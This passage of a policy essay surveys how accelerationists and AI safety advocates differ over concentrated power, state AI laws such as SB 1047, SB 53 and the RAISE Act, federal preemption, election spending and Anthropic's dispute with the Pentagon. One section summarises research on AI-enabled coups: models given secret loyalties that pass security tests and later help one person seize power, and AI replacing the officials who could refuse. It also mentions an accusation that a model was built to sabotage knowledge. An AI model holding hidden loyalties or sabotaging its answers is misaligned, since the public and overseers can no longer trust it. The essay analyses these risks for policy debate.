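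Thresholds do answer the simplest version of the capture charge. Suppose complying with a law costs $50 million a year. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance. A startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half of it. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing.

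Companies just above the threshold would still bear a disproportionate cost. One that earns $500 million would pay 10% of its revenue, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share, and it may be a more serious competitor than the startup. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, which probably costs far less, but requiring expensive testing would create this problem. Requirements that increased gradually with a company's size would avoid most of it.

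Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences in America. He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China. According to Kahn, Sacks summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks's two complaints about Anthropic don't fit together very well. If the queue holds up only the strongest models, it hurts Anthropic more than almost anyone and gives competitors time to catch up, which is a strange strategy for a company that wants to shut them out. But Amodei also supports testing open-weights models when they approach the frontier, so a competitor could be delayed just as it became a threat. If the delay were long, Sacks would have a point.

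Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This isn't a very useful comparison, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars. His other example, the car industry, is better. He concedes that it is fairly concentrated but doesn't think regulation is the main reason. Carmakers, like AI labs, have huge fixed costs, which can limit an industry to a few companies even without regulation.

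That is close to Amodei's own view. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have "nothing to do with regulation". He attributes this mainly to the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He says open weights help only somewhat because people still need chips to run the models, so some of the power moves to whoever owns the most chips.

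### Two routes to concentrated power

These arguments describe two ways a small group could end up in charge. One is licensing, where rules drive out competitors and leave a few companies allied with the state. The other is automation, where secrecy, AI labour and the cost of computing let a few people take control even if there are no rules.

| | Licensing route | Automation route |
|---|---|---|
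| Where it starts | Rules that only large companies can afford to follow | The cost of frontier computing, and AI that speeds up its makers' research |
| How rivals fall away | Startups can't pay for approval, and governments restrict open weights | Rivals fall behind, and the leader keeps its best models to itself |
| Who ends up with power | A few labs and the officials who protect them | A few executives or officials whose AI workers obey them |
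| Natural remedy | Fewer rules, open weights, more suppliers | Oversight of the leading labs, shared access, checks on whom the AI obeys |
| Main weakness | Can't explain concentration where there are no licences | Requires AI that can replace most of the people a government or company needs |

Verdon, Sacks and Andreessen mostly emphasise licensing as a route to concentrated power. Andreessen says officials told him they wanted only a few AI companies. Amodei emphasises the cost of computing. Buterin fears both routes, which helps to explain why he wants to slow AI down but won't trust one institution to do it.

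The routes can also combine. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government then began to study how losing access to frontier models would affect its economy and security, according to a report that Kahn cites. The United States did not need a general licensing system to gain this power over its allies, because a company under its jurisdiction had a model that others wanted.

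Verdon took the dispute between Anthropic and the administration as proof that concentrating AI backfires on the people who do it. He told Manifold that the problem would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had had models in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos. This is a fair point, but it implies that one lab had pulled well ahead in a country with almost no federal rules for frontier AI. He explains this by saying that Anthropic is obsessed with building one dominant AI despite a lack of market demand. Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers do want what it builds, and that revenue funds the next model.

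### What safety researchers say about seizing power

Some of the most detailed work on the danger of AI in too few hands comes from the safety camp, although Sacks's summary suggests that the camp overlooks this danger and worries instead about AI spreading. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has always needed help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep things running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove that protection.

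A plot is much more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose that each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, it would stay secret 90% of the time. These figures are only a rough illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust.

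Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen, and think that even established democracies are at risk:

- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.
- Someone inside an AI company gives its models a secret loyalty. The models pass their security tests, the army puts them to work, and they later help that person take power.
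- A few people in a lab or a government get AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design before anyone else has it, and use it to gain more power until they can stage a coup.

None of these requires a licensing law, but each fits Verdon's warning about who is drawn to concentrated power, and the culprit could easily be a lab leader or an official who promised to keep AI safe. Verdon's complaints sometimes come close to the idea of secret loyalties. He told Manifold that Anthropic had made Fable sabotage knowledge about machine learning, and warned that a company could serve its own interests by quietly steering what its AI tells people. He gave no details to support the accusation, but anyone who takes the general worry seriously has reason to want outsiders to test models for hidden aims.

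The research also shows a problem with Amodei's preferred rules: testing a model before public release delays customers' access, but it doesn't necessarily delay the lab's own use. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and has to wait until April to release it. For three months, only its staff can use the model, including to build the next one. Smaller rivals may catch up with the lab's public products while falling further behind in research. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover models that labs use internally.

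*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, these institutions have less reason to serve people. For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less to fear from unhappy citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. The changes can reinforce one another, as companies use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, then use favorable laws to grow richer.

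This suggests that decentralisation may not be enough, because power could be spread among thousands of competing companies and AI systems while ordinary people held hardly any of it. Competition might even make things worse, since a company that kept employing people out of loyalty would lose to one that replaced them with AI.

Verdon's wish for everyone to own a personal AI is at least a partial answer, because people who could no longer sell their labour might still have some computing power to sell. Whether that would be enough depends on how much they owned. A home computer won't give a person much influence if a data centre can do the same work a million times over. Verdon may also be less troubled by this future than most people, since he wants a morality that doesn't depend on whether a mind is biological and thinks humans and machines should align with each other. Accelerationists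 who want humans to stay in charge have more reason to worry.

### What evidence would separate the two routes

The simplest test is whether AI becomes concentrated before or after governments regulate it. So far concentration has come first, which favours the automation route. Kahn repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic, and says this is still true at the federal level. The frontier labs were already few and very large by then. Defenders of the licensing route could reply that the real damage would come later, once the labs had helped to write the rules.

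The effects of state laws could test that reply. If thresholds deter growth, companies should stay just under $500 million in revenue or sell themselves to a larger rival as they approach it. There should also be fewer new labs in places with strict rules than in similar places without them. If neither happens after several years, the fear of capture will look exaggerated, at least for laws that exempt small companies. A single state is a poor experiment, though, because a lab anywhere in the country may want to sell to Californians.

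Measuring how long the leader stays ahead would help settle the disagreement about growth. Suppose competitors and open-weights models usually match the best model within six months. If that gap stays the same or shrinks while AI does more of the research, Verdon's confidence in catching up will look justified. If it grows to nine months and then fifteen, the curve is starting to resemble Buterin's, and waiting for proof could be a mistake because the last part of the curve is so steep.

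Public models could give a false picture of this, since a lab can keep its best work to itself. The most informative figure would be the gap in capability between the models a lab uses internally and those it sells. Outsiders can't easily measure that gap, and people who fear either route have reason to want it published. An accelerationist could see whether officials and favoured companies have private access to something better, and a safety researcher could see whether anyone is getting close to the capabilities needed for a coup.

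The signs of gradual disempowerment would be economic. They include workers' share of national income, the share of tax that comes from wages, and whether governments keep responding to voters as both shares fall. We would learn little about licensing from these signs.

### Policies that could satisfy both fears

Some policies guard against one route to concentrated power without opening the other. Governments could buy AI for their armies and essential services from several independent companies, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. A secret loyalty in one company's models would then be less likely to give someone control of all these systems. This approach also fits Verdon's principle that a system should survive the loss of any single part. But it only helps if the companies are really independent, because companies that build on the same underlying model would share its hidden flaws.

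Reporting duties that increase with a company's size are another candidate. The largest labs would have to disclose what their internal models can do and who may use them, while a startup would have little or nothing to file. Safety researchers would learn about dangerous capabilities earlier. Verdon might object that it's best to have no regulation for now, but companies wouldn't need an official's permission to build anything, and disclosure would expose the private arrangements between labs and the state that he fears.

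Outside auditors could also look for secret loyalties, and developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the developers themselves. The camps may find it harder to agree here, because Verdon dislikes the idea of a committee hard-coding its beliefs into everyone's AI, and someone would still have to decide which seizures of power are illegal. Publishing the rules would help, because users and competitors could check whether the rules protect the constitution or only the company.

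Open weights address both fears only up to a point. Amodei wants to leave room for them while dealing with their particular risks, and Verdon wants as much capability as possible to spread. Both could accept releasing models well behind the frontier. They would disagree about a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, since nobody can recall published weights. Buterin might accept a delay that gave defenders time to prepare, but Verdon could reasonably ask who would use the model in the meantime.

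The funding and staffing of any supervising body would matter too. Amodei supports a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body might know more about AI than a government department and react faster. But if the largest labs paid for it and supplied most of its experts, it would be at obvious risk of regulatory capture. Smaller companies and open-source developers would need real votes on its rules, and its auditors would need to be free to publish findings that embarrassed the labs that paid them.

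## AI laws: from California's SB 1047 to the 2026 elections

Legislators have been arguing over several of these policies since 2024, when the two camps took opposing sides on California's SB 1047. The dispute has continued in debates over two state laws and repeated federal attempts to override such laws, and in the 2026 elections.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, according to The Verge's report on the veto (2024). Developers would have had to test the models for dangerous abilities, get an outside risk assessment and build in an "emergency stop" that shut the model down completely. Fines would have started at $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Companies that supplied the computing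 power would also have had duties, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have become the de facto national standard and that the tech industry lobbied intensely against it.

Accelerationists argued that the bill would entrench the largest firms. Very few startups spend $100 million on a model, but many build on open-weights models that a bigger company has trained. If that company could face penalties for what other people do with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and the startups would have to rent access to a closed lab's models. Requiring an emergency stop was also a problem for open weights, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Wiener amended the bill so that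 developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled. This resolved the objection to the emergency stop but left some of the worry about penalties.

Safety advocates thought the bill restrained the firms that accelerationists said it would protect. After the veto, Wiener complained that "massive corporations" building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The companies' behaviour mostly supports him, since Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Meta's opposition fits the accelerationist account, because Meta published its models' weights. But Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed, so they should have benefited from a law that drove out open competitors.

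Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as accelerationists had wanted, but his reasons matched neither camp's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a wider law. He also objected that it ignored how people use a model, so a large system would have to meet strict standards even when it performed basic functions, which is an argument for a narrower one. He didn't share the accelerationists' view of the risk. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

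Mowshowitz, a safety advocate who criticised the veto, called SB 1047 "centrally a transparency bill". Its opponents would probably not have described it that way, but transparency was the part of the bill that both sides could most easily agree on.

### The proposal by Ball and Kokotajlo

On October 15, 2024, about two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, had opposed SB 1047. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI earlier that year over safety concerns. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but had found "wide areas of agreement" in private conversation.

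Their argument starts from how little people know about where AI is heading. Forecasts for the next decade range from an AI that matters about as much as the word processor to one that amounts to a new and smarter species. The people best placed to know work inside a few companies that rarely publish their most advanced research. An uninformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. A lab could also build a world-changing system known only to its staff and perhaps to top American officials. They called that an imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

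They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

1. **Disclosure of new capabilities.** When a lab first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public. It doesn't have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the lab.
2. **Disclosure of training goals.** Labs publish the principles they train their models to follow. Users can then tell whether a strange behaviour is a fault or a design decision.
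3. **Published safety cases.** Labs explain why they believe a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They may redact trade secrets, and no regulator has to approve the document.
4. **Whistleblower protection.** Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks are safe from retaliation. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the text in SB 1047, which they thought was close to ideal.

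Transparency is common ground because people with opposite forecasts can both expect to gain from it. Those who think AI is easy to control expect disclosures to calm the public, while those who disagree expect them to raise the alarm. Anthropic later argued along similar lines for its own transparency proposal, saying that published safety practices would help policymakers find out whether they need further rules. An accelerationist could object that each disclosure makes the next regulation easier to pass. That is reasonable, but it amounts to preferring that voters stay uninformed, which is awkward for anyone who also fears secret arrangements between labs and the state.

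The article reaches the third level of agreement, since two people from opposite sides of a bitter fight signed one specific proposal. How far it represents agreement between the two camps depends on how we classify Ball. He doubted the need for much AI regulation and shared accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology, but someone who proposes legal duties for frontier labs is a moderate by e/acc standards. He and Kokotajlo wrote that people in the AI community were "probably long-run allies". In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* listed both men, alongside Yoshua Bengio, in a growing coalition for transparency.

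### From the proposal to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

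SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It omits SB 1047's emergency stop and state board. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Some of its measures follow the TIME article much more closely than others.

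| Ball and Kokotajlo's measure | Nearest duty in SB 53 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of new capabilities | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Notice to the public |
| Published training goals | Reports on new models state their intended uses and restrictions | The principles that developers train the model to follow |
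| Published safety cases | A public safety framework, with risk assessments in the reports on new models | A full argument that this particular model is safe |
| Whistleblower protection | A ban on retaliation, notice of rights and an anonymous internal channel | Cover for staff whose work doesn't involve serious safety risks |

The fourth measure survived most fully. The third survived in a weaker form, because a framework describes a company's general procedure, and a company can follow that procedure carefully and still release a dangerous model. The first comes closest to addressing the fear of secret power that Ball and Kokotajlo shared, but only the state receives the information, not the public.

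Wiener may not have borrowed from the article, despite the resemblance, since SB 1047 already contained the whistleblower protections and the Assembly's analysts credit Newsom's experts with the new approach. Safety advocates gave up the emergency stop and compulsory outside assessment, while sceptics of regulation who followed Ball dropped their objection to compulsory disclosure.

Ball also helped justify the new law's focus on companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. That approach addresses one of Newsom's worries about SB 1047, because a company that spends billions on research can't escape its duties by training a cheaper model. SB 53 adopts this approach only in part, since a developer has to cross the computing threshold before its revenue matters.

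### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on SB 53. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, co-wrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

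Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks SB 53. Both laws require a published safety framework and reports on new models. New York's is stricter in some places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $3 million for a repeated violation, compared with $1 million. New York's law is weaker on whistleblower protections, Ball and Kokotajlo's fourth measure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists only the California law and SB 315, a similar Illinois bill, as having notable ones. SB 315 also requires independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not.

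The accelerationists who supported these laws were moderates such as Ball. More committed accelerationists opposed them. Within weeks of SB 53 becoming law, Krishnan attacked the use of California to set rules for the whole country, and Andreessen and Horowitz paid for a campaign to replace state laws with a single national rulebook. Verdon told Manifold that he thought no existing proposal had the right scope. On the safety side, Anthropic backed SB 53, which it would have to obey.

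### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, as part of a budget package. They later offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the package. Senators of both parties voted against the moratorium, though some could have done so to protect children's safety laws without having any opinion on frontier AI.

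The supporters of preemption kept trying.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress circulate new language and consider adding it to the annual defence bill | They drop it from the defence bill |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | Colorado rewrites its AI law before a court rules on suits from the Justice Department and xAI |
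| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law follows |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft that blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Safety groups object |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | The privacy group EPIC replies that the commission has no such power |
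| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan turn part of their draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covered the November attempt, and *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* covered its failure. The rest of this account comes mostly from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The executive branch came closest to success in Colorado. EPIC complained that the new version of the state's law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the changes, although no court had ruled that the federal government was right.

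Federal preemption of state AI laws puts both camps in an awkward position. Accelerationists who distrust central planning want a single set of federal rules, while safety advocates who would like national or even worldwide limits defend the states' right to experiment. Beff Jezos and bayeslord had praised variety because it helps a civilisation adapt, which would seem to favour letting state laws differ. Accelerationists can reply that fifty laws don't produce fifty experiments if every lab sells in every state, since a lab will usually build one product that satisfies the strictest of them. A single state can therefore set policy for people who never voted for its legislature. This reply is less persuasive while the strictest states have nearly identical laws that mainly require paperwork.

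Safety advocates defend state laws largely because Congress has passed nothing to replace them. They liked much of the June draft, called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits every six months by licensed independent organisations, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires, and it included whistleblower protections, though somewhat weaker than SB 53's. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but a net loss because of its preemption clause. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state.

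The July bill was more careful. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The duties would increase with size:

- every developer of a frontier model reports on new models and on serious incidents;
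- a developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years also publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual audit;
- one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending also pays independent experts to assess its risks continuously.

A schedule like this largely addresses the accelerationist complaint about regulatory capture, but it deals less well with cheap but powerful models. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary describes no power to lower them.

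The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could demand a hearing. Safety advocates have reason to welcome that the power covers internal use. Accelerationists could point out that an order can apply to a single company, unlike Buterin's all-or-nothing hardware pause.

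### Where preemption stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides state AI laws. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act is about to take effect. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as the June draft did. A federal ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and apply the 15-day rule in states with no deadline. Accelerationists would get very little from a floor, because a lab that sells in New York would still have to meet the 72-hour deadline. Someone would also have to decide what "more protective" means when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another.

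The dispute is therefore mostly about who makes the rules. The June draft and SB 53 differ much less in content than SB 53 and SB 1047 do.

### Rival money in the elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its other biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which formed months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that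 it not spend the money on elections.

Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's super PAC had raised an enormous fund, used some of it to punish a few opponents and spread the rest among allies in both parties. A few defeats can be enough, because if 500 legislators see one colleague lose after an $8 million campaign, all of them have a reason to hesitate before writing a similar bill.

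The colleague in this case was Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

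Bores lost, although his side had spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had beaten an author of the RAISE Act without getting a representative who opposed such laws. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings.

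Both networks were more cautious afterwards. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats.

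Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, which suggests that a good year for Democrats explains much of the result. Voters were also angry about data centres, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes, and a person can vote against a noisy data centre nearby without having any view on catastrophic risk.

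The combined figures for crypto and AI money also need care, because about two thirds of the industries' total spending came from crypto. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses for their super PACs in the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. A point in White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), probably matters more for AI laws. She writes that the crypto groups owe much of their influence to legislators' fear of them, and that this fear is harder to maintain after such visible defeats. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

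### The autumn campaign against safety advocates

The argument online got much nastier while the networks were holding back in close races. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that drew more than 173 million views. Amodei, Altman and Musk then endorsed finding ways to pace frontier development, and many legislators called for regulation. Many attacks on safety advocates followed almost immediately.

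Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets using keyword searches and AI tools, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, the All-In podcast or the White House. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

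Johnston, who sides with the safety advocates, describes a concerted campaign, but his evidence doesn't quite establish one. The accounts had overlapping interests and posted the same arguments in the same weeks, but people who already disagree with a viral post will also attack it in the same week without coordinating. He searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample doesn't show what share of criticism came from the industry. He acknowledges that some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry, and that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. Messages between the organisers, or payments for posts, would be better evidence of coordination than timing.

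One of the attacks was that safety advocates wanted to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. This turned the fear of concentrated power, on which Ball and Kokotajlo had based a joint proposal, into a reason to distrust anyone who proposed a rule. Another was at least a policy argument, that existing liability law could replace regulation. Buterin had made a related argument, though he wanted new liability rules and kept a pause as a fallback.

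Safety advocates also used harsh language. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) called the argument that America can't slow down because of China a "self-serving con". He sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that supports safeguards. His article answers the argument about China in some detail, but accelerationists who see their whole outlook described as the real threat are unlikely to read that far.

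### Whether the money widened the gap

The disagreement predated the money. The Senate voted on the moratorium a month before Leading the Future existed, and the dispute over SB 1047 began a year before that. The money also didn't stop the policy texts from converging. Hochul brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53 while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, and two members of Congress from opposite parties produced a federal version of the same duties in the month he lost.

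Policy disagreement still doesn't easily explain why Leading the Future targeted Bores. By the time New Yorkers voted, his law required roughly what California's did, and most of that resembled what an opponent of SB 1047 had requested in 2024. Leading the Future could say that Bores had first written a stricter bill and that the group objected to state laws of any strength. But other legislators learn from an $8.1 million campaign that accepting a compromise won't protect them, which makes the next compromise less attractive. Public First's $15 million has a similar effect, because a candidate can now raise money by being a target.

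Much of the money on both sides came from people at frontier labs or their investors. Brockman and Amodei run competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives signed the same warning about extinction. Some of the apparent conflict between accelerationists and safety advocates was probably a fight between the two companies over which rules they would have to follow.

The gap between the two sides has widened, most clearly in personal relations. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo could disagree about a bill, talk privately and publish a list of what they both wanted. Two people doing the same in the autumn of 2026 would have had to justify it to allies who were calling the other side a cult or a con. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million. If it spent some of that campaigning for a federal transparency law that left stronger state laws in force, its donors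 would be paying for rules they had tried to prevent, and safety advocates would have a good reason to take the offer seriously.

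## Distrust of state control: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Both camps say they fear a state that controls what AI may say or do, although in disputes over AI laws accelerationists mostly resisted government power and safety advocates mostly asked for more of it. In February 2026 the Trump administration, which many accelerationists had supported, blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models without restriction. To oppose state control consistently, accelerationists had to defend Anthropic, one of their main opponents.

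### What each camp fears from the state

Andreessen traces his fear to a visit to the White House with Horowitz in May 2024. In interviews after that year's election, he said senior Biden officials told them that two or three large companies would run AI under close government control, and that there was no point in funding startups. He said that when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. He cites this as one reason he endorsed Trump.

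Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he had met Andreessen once. He wouldn't discuss who said what, but he pointed to the administration's record on competition, including guidance that agencies should buy AI from a range of suppliers. The public record mostly supports Buchanan. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on them but not to get a licence, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights. Officials may still have said what Andreessen remembers, since plans for a second term would leave little public record.

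Andreessen also complains about political slant. He wrote in June 2023 that AI would probably become the "control layer" for everything, which would give great power to whoever decides what it may say. Many accelerationists felt vindicated in February 2024, when Google's image generator drew people of various races in Nazi-era uniforms and Google stopped it from drawing people.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order directing agencies to buy language models only from developers that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A supplier that broke these terms might have to pay for removing its model. But the order also stated that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers, and it allowed exceptions for national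 security systems.

Trump's order was an early test of whether accelerationists would object when their own side held power. A government can reasonably choose what it buys, but labs usually train one model for many customers, so the terms of a federal contract can affect the model every customer gets. Accelerationists make the same argument against strict state laws. Officials also have to decide which answers count as neutral. If a Democratic president had told agencies to avoid models that express some conservative view, accelerationists would probably have called it speech control. Sacks promoted the order, and leading accelerationists didn't campaign against it as they had against Biden's.

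Safety advocates have a different problem, because many want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and it could misuse that power. The most detailed attempt to deal with this is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable.

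He would limit that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though he doesn't explain in the essay how this would work. A government agency or government-licensed private organisations could do the testing.

Another part of the essay would limit the state itself. Amodei would:

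- require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and other lawful oversight, perhaps by giving judges an off switch;
- ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for the police;
- stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk;
- give anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit, access to AI as capable as the government uses against them.

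Accelerationists could support most of this list. Amodei accepts their argument, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. By then he had direct experience of the danger of government control.

### How the dispute began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans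 and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

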